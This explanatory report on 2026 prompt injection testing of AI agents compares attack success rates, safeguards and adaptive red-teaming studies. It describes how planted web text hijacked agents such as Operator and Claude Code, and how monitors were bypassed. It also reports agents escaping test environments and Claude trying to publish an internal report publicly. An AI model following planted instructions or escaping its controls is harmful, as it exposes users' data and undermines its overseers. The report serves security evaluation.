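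Anthropic has also invited outsiders to attack its latest models directly, through a bug bounty that pays them for the weaknesses they find. The bounty for Claude Opus 5 wasn't ready when Anthropic published the model's system card, so the July results don't include it.

### Results for Claude Opus 5

The system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, contains results from several of these methods. Anthropic ran the prompt injection tests itself, including those on its competitors' models.

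Anthropic compared its models with competitors' models using attacks from a newer Gray Swan competition with 28 scenarios. AISI, CAISI and other developers helped build this benchmark. The harmful actions were hard to reverse, such as stealing or destroying data, taking over a system or making a payment. Anthropic removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed within 15 attempts.

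| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a table that puts its own models in the first four places, but the test conditions don't seem to have favoured them. Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards, whereas it used competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some. The earlier competition supports the general pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model there too, and the researchers who published the results included staff from OpenAI and Meta.

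The table leaves out Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because it was one of the models the contestants had attacked directly. Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not directly comparable.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each of k independent attempts on one agent succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula applies when one instruction reaches many agents.

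A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%. Anthropic measured 20.0%, about half that.

The prediction is too high because weaknesses cluster in certain scenarios. If Sol were vulnerable in only 6 of the 28 scenarios, and an attack in one of those worked 14.5% of the time, the average over all 28 would still be 3.1%. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 90% of the time in the 6 weak scenarios and never in the other 22, or about 19% overall. This example is invented, and the real pattern is surely less tidy, but 19% is close to the measured result.

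The same thing happens whenever some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Extra attempts add little in a scenario where the attacker would probably have succeeded already, and nothing where no attack works. The effect also appears in the results for Anthropic's models. The formula gives about 7% for Opus 4.8 and 3% for Opus 5, but the measured rates were lower, at 5.5% and 2.0%.

Successful attacks were more clustered when Anthropic tested Opus 5 in computer use. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. It succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15, all in the same scenario, where its success rate was about 7.5%. If Shade had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, it would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

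The average of 0.54% therefore describes neither kind of scenario well. In each of 13 scenarios, all 200 of Shade's attempts failed. In the remaining one, if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. A user whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the average, but Anthropic doesn't identify the scenario.

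Against Opus 4.8, Shade succeeded in 7.14% of attempts, or about 200 times. Those successes were spread over 7 of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate averaged 14%. Opus 5 had only one weak scenario, and Shade's success rate there was about half that average.

### The same model at different kinds of work

The next table gives results from the July system card for three kinds of work. Each cell shows the share of successful attempts, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. Safeguards were off, and the models used extended thinking, a setting in which they reason longer before acting.

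| Model | Computer use (Shade) | Browser (professional red teamers) | Coding (Shade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 |

Mythos 5 was nearly as resistant as Opus 5 in computer use but eight times as easy to trick in the browser. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four in the browser and in coding, but not in computer use. A company that chose a model by its score on one kind of work could therefore pick one that is easy to trick in another. These agents also switch between clicking, browsing and writing code within a single task, so an attacker can target whichever is weakest.

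Shade's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in both tests, but the successful attacks in coding were spread over 13 scenarios instead of one. An attacker who doesn't know exactly what the agent is doing would probably prefer to target the coding agent.

The coding test was also slightly easier for the models in one respect, because Anthropic had tuned the attacker on an earlier set of models and then used it against the new ones. For the computer-use test, Anthropic tuned the attacker directly on the test scenarios.

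Probes that inspect incoming content for planted instructions lowered Shade's success rate on Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25% (about 7 successes) in computer use, and from 0.56% to 0.18% in coding. With the company's strongest safeguards, none of the browser attacks worked on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, though that result depends on how good the attacks were.

### Does the agent refuse a harmful user?

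Anthropic also tests what happens when the user is the bad actor, which prompt injection tests don't measure. It gives the agent harmful tasks and counts how often it refuses. The computer-use version has 112 tasks in three areas: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, producing and spreading harmful content, and large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the time without safeguards, which is equivalent to carrying out 7 of the 112 tasks. Mythos 5 refused 85.71%, Sonnet 5 84.68% and Opus 4.8 81.70%. Opus 5 improved mainly on requests to compile information about private individuals or produce fraudulent documents.

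An agent could refuse 100% of malicious requests by refusing everything, so a refusal rate is more informative alongside a measure of usefulness. Anthropic reports both for Claude Code. It gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each request 10 times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests, compared with 89.00% for Opus 5, but it completed only 91.55% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 5 completed 99.82%.

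A refusal rate also depends heavily on which tasks the testers chose. In a February 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had refused 88.34% of harmful computer-use tasks. The same card describes newer tests in which Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 were more open to misuse when they operated a screen. In some cases, they knowingly gave small amounts of help to people working towards chemical weapons.

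The 112-task test is probably weakest on carefully disguised tasks like those in AgentHazard. A single refusal rate doesn't show how many more tasks the agent would carry out for a user who kept rewording the request.

Anthropic separately tests what a model could do if it didn't refuse. It trained a version of Opus 5 with fewer of the usual restraints and had it run simulated political influence campaigns on social media over several weeks, with account bans and posting limits. It scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voting and 26.0 on one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic concluded that a real campaign would still need a lot of human direction. The released model refused both tasks.

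### How the scores changed during 2026

In February, Shade's first attempt on Opus 4.6 in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards and 9.7% with them. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic didn't state the number of scenarios, but all the percentages for 200 attempts are multiples of one fourteenth. If there were 14 scenarios, as in July, Shade succeeded in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them.

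Anthropic's February system card implies that Shade succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 11 scenarios without safeguards. The July card gives 7 for Opus 4.8 (system card published 28 May), 4 each for Mythos 5 (9 June) and Sonnet 5 (30 June), and 1 for Opus 5. This is a large improvement in under six months. An easier test seems unlikely to explain it, because Anthropic had said in February that it would use the same strengthened attacker in future reports.

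A score can depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking stopped every attack by the older version of Shade. The stronger version succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 78.6% of scenarios.

The coding and browser figures can't be compared across the year in the same way. In February, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, and an Anthropic attacker succeeded in 0.29% of attempts in the browser. By July, the rates for Opus 4.8 were 7.03% in coding and 31.5% in the browser. Opus 4.8 may have been somewhat less resistant to attack, but Anthropic had also changed the tests. For the browser test, it replaced 389 scenarios that used automatically generated attacks with 129 that used attacks from professionals. It is therefore much safer to compare scores within one system card than scores from two.

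OpenAI added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card on 3 August. TechRepublic reports that Sol failed against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks through outside content, such as emails and web pages, succeeded far more often, at rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

Sol's 3.77% is close to the 3.1% per attempt that Anthropic measured, but the two companies' tests ranked the models differently. Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's tests and by far the least resistant in Anthropic's. Both results could be correct, since the companies used different attacks and scenarios. A small difference between two models on one company's test is therefore weak evidence about which is safer.

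The developers also report their results differently. In early 2026, VentureBeat drew attention to the detail in Anthropic's February card, which separates the rates by type of work, number of attempts and safeguards. But Anthropic's results for Shade and the browser test cover only its own models, so they can't show how a competitor's models would do against an adaptive attacker. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average over attempts, which on its own can't show whether Sol has one serious weakness or many small ones.

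OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. That wording could describe a drop from 3.77% to 2% or to 0.1%. OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it much less likely than before to take potentially destructive actions. That result is reassuring about the agent's own mistakes, but it doesn't measure how Astra responds to an attacker. Anthropic's July comparison doesn't cover Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, because both came out later.

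### Why the tests need closed settings

All four methods involve trying to make an agent do harm, so testers must make sure that a successful attack hurts nobody. In the Gray Swan competition, the computer-use agents worked on small websites that the organisers had built. When other agents called a tool, the reply often came from an AI model or a prepared file. An agent could "send" a stolen document, and the program would record a successful attack without sending anything.

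A closed setting needs imitation websites, imitation accounts and invented personal data. It also needs a barrier between the agent and the real internet, and someone who can stop the run. The barrier matters most with capable agents, because they may try routes that the testers never considered.

During several security evaluations in 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of the test environment and reached real organisations, including in the cases at Hugging Face and AISI. No outsider had tricked these agents. The incidents are evidence about the tests, which were less closed than the testers believed. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after such disclosures.

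The same mistake could be worse in a test of prompt injection, because the testers supply instructions to steal or destroy something. An agent that can reach the real internet might carry out those instructions against real people.

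## How far can a good test score be trusted?

In the best result in the Claude Opus 5 system card, no attack hijacked the agent in any of 129 browser scenarios while auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, was on. The attacks came from professional red teamers and were given 10 attempts in each scenario. Auto mode combines probes, which look for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

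The score of zero depends heavily on those safeguards. Without them, the attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 and 31.5% on the older Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, so the two models scored almost the same. The test is therefore better evidence about auto mode than about Opus 5, and a company that builds its own product on Opus 5 without auto mode can't count on the same result. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic gives no browser result for the probes alone.

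### What zero successes can prove

An attack that works once in a thousand attempts will probably fail a hundred times in a row. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true rate could be when every attempt has failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible p is the one at which this would still happen 5% of the time:

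(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one success.

For 1,290 attempts, 3/n is about 0.23%. But the ten attempts in each scenario share a task, a website and an attacker's goal, so they are not independent, and successful attacks tend to cluster in a few scenarios. It is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which makes 3/n about 2.3%. The result therefore can't rule out that an attack would succeed within ten attempts in about one scenario in 43. Anthropic also ran the test without extended thinking and again found no successful attacks. That doubles the number of attempts but adds no new scenarios, so the bound stays at 2.3%.

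Ten attempts are also too few to test a single scenario thoroughly. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all ten would fail in about 90% of tests. In the browser test that Anthropic published in November 2025, the attacker had 100 attempts per scenario, so the chance of missing the same weakness would have been about 37%.

These limits apply only to attacks and scenarios like the ones Anthropic tested. The rule of three assumes the tests are a random sample of what the agent will meet, but a bad actor looks for something the developer didn't try.

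### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined how well 12 defences work when the attacker adapts to them. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to help its own user do something harmful). Most of their creators had reported attack success rates near zero.

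| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
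| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. Its creators had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks. On the same kind of task, adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Against two other defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

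Nasr and colleagues mostly used programs that wrote an attack, measured how well it did and revised it. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared a program with the contestants, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together broke every scenario. People may no longer be better than programs at this, since OpenAI's GPT-Red did much better than human testers in OpenAI's own 2026 comparison.

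The study gave attackers plenty of computing power and, when they attacked a filter, let their program see how confident the filter was. The researchers were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much work a criminal would need to defeat it. Auto mode was not among the 12 defences, and much of the testing involved plain text tasks or agents that used ready-made tools, such as chat and calendar tools, instead of a screen and mouse. The results therefore don't show that auto mode would fail in the same way. But they are strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate against a fixed set of attacks is little reason to trust a defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust.

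Anthropic cites the study in the Opus 5 system card as a reason to use adaptive attackers, and it classes the browser test as adaptive. It is less clear how far that test meets the researchers' standard, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the red teamers could practise against auto mode itself. Many other published scores fall well short of that standard. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a November paper on automated testing, most reported attack success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks.

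### When weak ability passes for safety

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent tried to obey the attacker but lacked the skill to finish the task. To measure this, *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) counted attempts and successes separately.

The researchers connected a virtual desktop to copies of three kinds of website, for file sharing, public discussion and workplace chat. They paired each of 9 ordinary jobs, such as installing software, with each of 24 harmful goals, such as stealing files, deleting data or shutting down part of the system. Each pair came in four versions, making 864 tests. The attacker could only add text where an ordinary user could, for example in a forum comment or a shared document.

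In the main experiment, the agent started on the page with the planted text, so it couldn't avoid the attack by getting lost. Each test ran three times, and the attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. A program checked whether the agent had completed the harmful task, and an AI judge decided whether the agent had attempted it.

| Agent | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
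| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general set-up | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general set-up | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with an inattentive user | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, with an attentive user | 14.1% | 7.6% |

The gap between attempted and completed attacks was widest for theft. Deleting a file may take a single command, but stealing one means finding it, copying it and sending it somewhere. On the imitation forum, GPT-4o attempted 88% of the thefts and completed none, so a test that counted only completed thefts would have given it a perfect safety score.

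Operator's two rows differ only in what the researchers assumed about the user. Operator sometimes paused to ask for permission or to warn of a suspected attack. With an attentive user, an attack failed if Operator paused at the right moment. Four times as many attacks succeeded with an inattentive user, who approved everything. Operator's low score therefore depends partly on the assumption that the user reads every warning.

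#### How the result changed as agents improved

Liao and colleagues later had several agents, including newer ones, do whole tasks from the beginning, so the agents had to find the page with the planted text themselves. The researchers chose 50 tasks on which attacks had worked especially well, so the rates they measured are for high-risk tasks and don't describe ordinary use.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Failed because the agent got lost or couldn't finish | Failed because the agent detected the attack |
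|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate of 50%, but for different reasons. Attacks on 3.7 Sonnet failed mostly because it couldn't find the page or finish the harmful task. Opus 4.6 had no such trouble and resisted only by recognising attacks. A more capable but otherwise unchanged 3.7 Sonnet would probably have scored much worse. Something like this seems to have happened with Opus 4.5, which rarely got lost, rarely noticed an attack, and had an attack success rate of 83%.

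That 83% is surprising, because Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition, where only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. The choice of high-risk tasks explains part of the difference, and the kind of task probably matters too. In RedTeamCUA, the user had sent the agent to a page to learn how to do something, so the agent had good reason to follow instructions it found there. The attacker only had to make the harmful step look like part of the procedure. Liao and colleagues used the same general pattern against every model, fitting it to the subject of the page but not to the model.

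Weak ability probably doesn't explain the zero in the Opus 5 test, because Opus 5 is among the more capable agents of 2026 and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack. An attempt rate is still worth asking for with an older or cheaper agent.

### What outsiders found after release

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 with a monitor that had caught 99% of attacks in the company's own test. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, then paid $200 for a month's access and tried to get past Operator's protections.

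*ChatGPT Operator*, by Embrace The Red, reports that text a tester had posted on a public page made Operator open websites where the user was logged in and pass on private details. He obtained the private email address from a Hacker News account, and a home address and telephone number from Booking.com. Neither the monitor nor the requests for confirmation prevented these leaks. These safeguards worked better when he tried to make Operator change information on a website, because it generally asked the user first. In one early test, though, it changed his GitHub status without asking.

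Rehberger reported the attacks to OpenAI, and about two weeks later they stopped working. His findings show that a single person could find a gap in the safeguards within weeks of the release. They don't show that OpenAI's 99% was wrong, because he could watch the finished safeguards react and then look for actions they didn't cover.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's browser, Atlas. Users shared working attacks within days of its launch in October 2025, Fortune reported. LayerX got past Atlas's guardrails in June 2026, according to Mascellino, and Zenity did too in August.

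Outsiders also find flaws that prompt injection tests don't measure. TechRadar's *Experts warn Claude Chrome extension could let hackers hijack online browsing* describes a fault in Anthropic's browser extension, which trusted certain websites too much. An attacker could take control when the user just visited a page. Koi Security found the fault, and Anthropic repaired it. A model could resist every planted instruction in a test and still be exposed to a fault like this, because the fault is in the program around the model.

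#### Another zero for auto mode

In July 2026, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and attacked each one ten times. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. By the rule of three, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as about 0.4% of attempts, or about 4% of scenarios.

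*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) tested how well the result held up against an attack designed for this particular target. Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, reported success rates of 60–80% against Opus 5. The user had only asked for a summary of a website, and the agent ended up running the attacker's code. Rehberger stresses that his sample was small, so the true rate could be well below 60%, but even a handful of successes is more than one would expect at a rate of 0.4%.

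Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs measured how auto mode did across 72 scenarios, while Rehberger looked for one weakness and attacked it repeatedly. The 72 scenarios are better evidence of how often ordinary attacks would succeed. Rehberger's result shows that a skilled attacker can get through the version he tested.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. By then auto mode had been Claude Code's default for about two weeks. Rehberger attacked a coding agent, so his result doesn't directly contradict the zero in the browser test, but both products rely on the same two layers of protection.

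### Do real attackers have a harder job?

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker can optimise directly against the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. It thinks real attackers typically have neither advantage, since they don't know how their target has set up the agent, and every further attempt makes it more likely that someone will notice. If Anthropic is right, the attack success rates measured in these tests overstate the danger.

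The reply is convincing for an attack on one organisation. Suppose a criminal wants to trick the agent in a hospital's billing office. They probably don't know what instructions the hospital has given it, which programs it uses or what staff ask it to do. They can't watch it react, and a hundred strange emails to the same office would attract attention.

It is much less convincing for an instruction that an attacker plants once on a public page. Thousands of agents may read it, each on behalf of a different user, so the attacker gets thousands of attempts without targeting anyone twice. Anthropic notes in the same system card that one planted text can compromise any agent that processes it. After 1,290 failed attempts, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.23%. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker would hijack about 23 of them. A developer that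 monitors all its users' agents might block the page for everyone else after the first few alarms, but only if the attack sets them off.

Attackers can also practise. Anyone can subscribe to a popular product and learn how it is set up by experimenting on their own account, as Rehberger did with Operator. Getting caught may also have few consequences. When some of his tests set off OpenAI's monitor, he waited a few days, refined the attack and tried again, often successfully. OpenAI may have become quicker to respond since early 2025, and a criminal who practised for months would leave more traces than he did. But the risk of detection hinders attackers much only if the developer acts on what it detects.

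Anthropic's reply also applies least to its best result, the zero in the browser test. Gray Swan's attack program Shade had 200 attempts per scenario in the computer-use and coding tests, a substantial advantage over most criminals. The browser test allowed only 10, and a patient criminal could easily make more. The reply is therefore a fair reason to read Shade's 0.54% success rate against Opus 5 in computer use as pessimistic for a targeted attack, but a weak reason to treat the browser zero as a safe upper limit.

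### How independent experts judged the Opus 5 results

A week after the system card appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in a short post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A reader objected that nobody has proved it impossible, and that a model with a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The disagreement makes little practical difference for the agents on sale in 2026, since the reader agreed that current designs may always be open to some confusion between the two.

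The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, was more enthusiastic than the article, which says that the zero holds only with auto mode and that, without it, Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, said of the Trajectory Labs result that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude. After Rehberger published his attack, Willison (2026) called him one of the most credible researchers in the field and noted that in a few cases auto mode had stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code.

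These are informed opinions about Anthropic's numbers, and none of the three repeated the browser test. Readers also can't check the zero against other companies' results. The 129 scenarios are Anthropic's own, and a VentureBeat comparison from before the release of Opus 5 found few comparable results. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, from a test that used known attacks on the model's connections to other services. Google had published no prompt injection score for its Gemini 3 models. A missing score is not evidence that a model is weak, but without one a buyer can't compare that model with others.

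Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card, so the improvement doesn't seem to have been a fluke of one model. But resisting prompt injection evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse malicious requests from its own user. In tests of such requests, run without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused least often of the models Anthropic compared.

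The choice of test can greatly affect how safe a model appears, as results for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 show. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a screen. A buyer who saw only the adaptive tests would have thought it about as safe as Anthropic's best models for that work.

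## What safeguards are added, and what do they cost in usefulness?

Developers put several safeguards around an agent because each one misses some attacks. Each also inconveniences honest users, for example with a wait, an extra click or a refused request. OpenAI's January 2025 report on Operator is still one of the few sources with figures on both protection and inconvenience. Anthropic's example of a malicious email shows how the safeguards work in turn. A user asks for draft replies to meeting requests, and a vendor's email contains a hidden instruction to forward every confidential message to a stranger.

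### Limits on what the agent can reach

An attacker who takes over an agent on a separate machine with no saved passwords gains very little. A list of approved websites stops the agent from uploading files to the attacker's own site. These limits hold even if the attack has fooled the model completely.

Limits on reach can only exclude what the task doesn't need, though, so they wouldn't stop the vendor's email. The agent needs the inbox to draft the replies, so the mail service has to be on the approved list, and the forwarding happens inside that service.

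Safeguards also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox, which keeps the agent's tools from damaging anything outside it, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. A configuration mistake can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Many programmers choose less protection. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

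### Training the model to resist

Training may lead the model to ignore instructions in hidden text. In OpenAI's test, it reduced Operator's susceptibility from 62% with no mitigations to 23%. Training doesn't interrupt the user, but it might make the agent worse at its work or too quick to refuse.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined whether ability and safety conflict. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on recordings of three kinds of run. In 2,199 recordings, an agent completed an ordinary task. In 460, it avoided a hazard, such as a deceptive pop-up or an imitation website, and still finished the task. In the other 81, it refused because the request was harmful or there was no safe way to finish.

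The researchers measured ability on OSWorld and safety on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the user's requests are harmless but carrying them out in a risky setting can cause harm.

| Training | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
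| Ordinary tasks and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three, then reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Ability alone evidently doesn't bring safety. The much stronger Qwen3.7-Plus completed 73.3% of OSWorld tasks but also avoided only 5% of the attacks. Training for both ability and safety improved both scores, so the two goals are largely compatible. However, adding the 81 refusals to the other recordings lowered task completion by about 3.5 points, and replacing the recordings of avoided hazards with more refusals lowered it by another 6.5 points without making the model any safer.

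The safety score may not reflect all of the lost usefulness. OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided whenever the harm doesn't happen, even if the agent refuses the honest user's request or fails at it. Refusal examples accounted for most of the gain, so the trained agent may often have abandoned tasks that it could have finished safely. OSWorld wouldn't show this, because its tasks contain no planted hazards. More than a third of the attacks still succeeded against the final model.

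### Monitors of incoming content

Operator's monitor paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. OpenAI tested it on 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, and it caught all but one (99%). The one it missed was a borderline example that Operator had resisted anyway. With a sample this small, the true miss rate for such attacks could plausibly be as high as 6%, and it could be higher for new kinds of attack.

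The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.34%. That sounds negligible, but an agent sees many screens during a task. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of 100 screens is:

1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^100 ≈ 29%

In a task of 300 screens, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 63% if false alarms were independent. In practice they probably cluster, since a task like sorting a spam folder would involve many suspicious screens in a row. Fewer tasks would then be interrupted, but some would be interrupted several times.

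Real attacks are also much rarer than they were in OpenAI's test. If one screen in 100,000 contained an attack, the monitor would, at the measured rates, raise about 340 false alarms for every attack it caught. A user who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

When a monitor flags a possible attack, developers can have the agent ask the user for confirmation or give the model a warning, rather than stop the agent. In September 2025, Claude asked the user to confirm before continuing when a classifier flagged a screenshot. Anthropic let developers opt out of this because some agents run unattended. Claude Code now adds a warning to the model's input instead. This doesn't interrupt the user, but it works only if the model heeds the warning, and that is the same model the attacker is trying to fool. Monitors also work better in some settings than others. In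 July 2026, Anthropic's probes lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use.

### Checks on outgoing actions

A check on outgoing actions can catch an attack that the monitor didn't recognise. For example, if the user asked for draft replies, forwarding confidential messages to a stranger looks wrong however the attacker worded the instruction.

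The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. In one case at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic says the classifier blocked the attempt.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. OpenAI has a similar check for its Codex agent. In the July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with the check on. OpenAI has since updated the check.

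Such a check is weakest when the harmful action resembles the task. If the user had asked the agent to send replies instead of drafting them, a reply giving the vendor confidential details might have looked ordinary. A harmful task split into steps is also hard to catch, because each step is acceptable on its own.

The drawback is that the classifier may block something the user wanted. In real use inside Anthropic, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. If these errors are independent, a task of 100 checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one needless block. At Gusto, a customer, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, though some of those blocks were presumably justified. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

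A blocked agent usually looks for another way to finish the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that this is often desirable but can feel like overreach if the user objected to the whole idea, not just one method.

### Confirmation by the user

An agent can also ask its user for confirmation before it sends an email, buys something or deletes a file. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI estimated that these requests reduced the risk from the model's own mistakes by about 90%, but that estimate is plausible only if users read what they approve.

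#### What approval is worth when users don't read

To measure how often people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

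If Operator's users had been as inattentive as these testers, its requests would have stopped about one harmful action in eight (92% × 13.6% ≈ 12.5%). This is a rough illustration, because the testers were reading typed commands instead of looking at a screen, and they worked in a test environment where a bad command would have done them no harm. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most prompts with the classifier.

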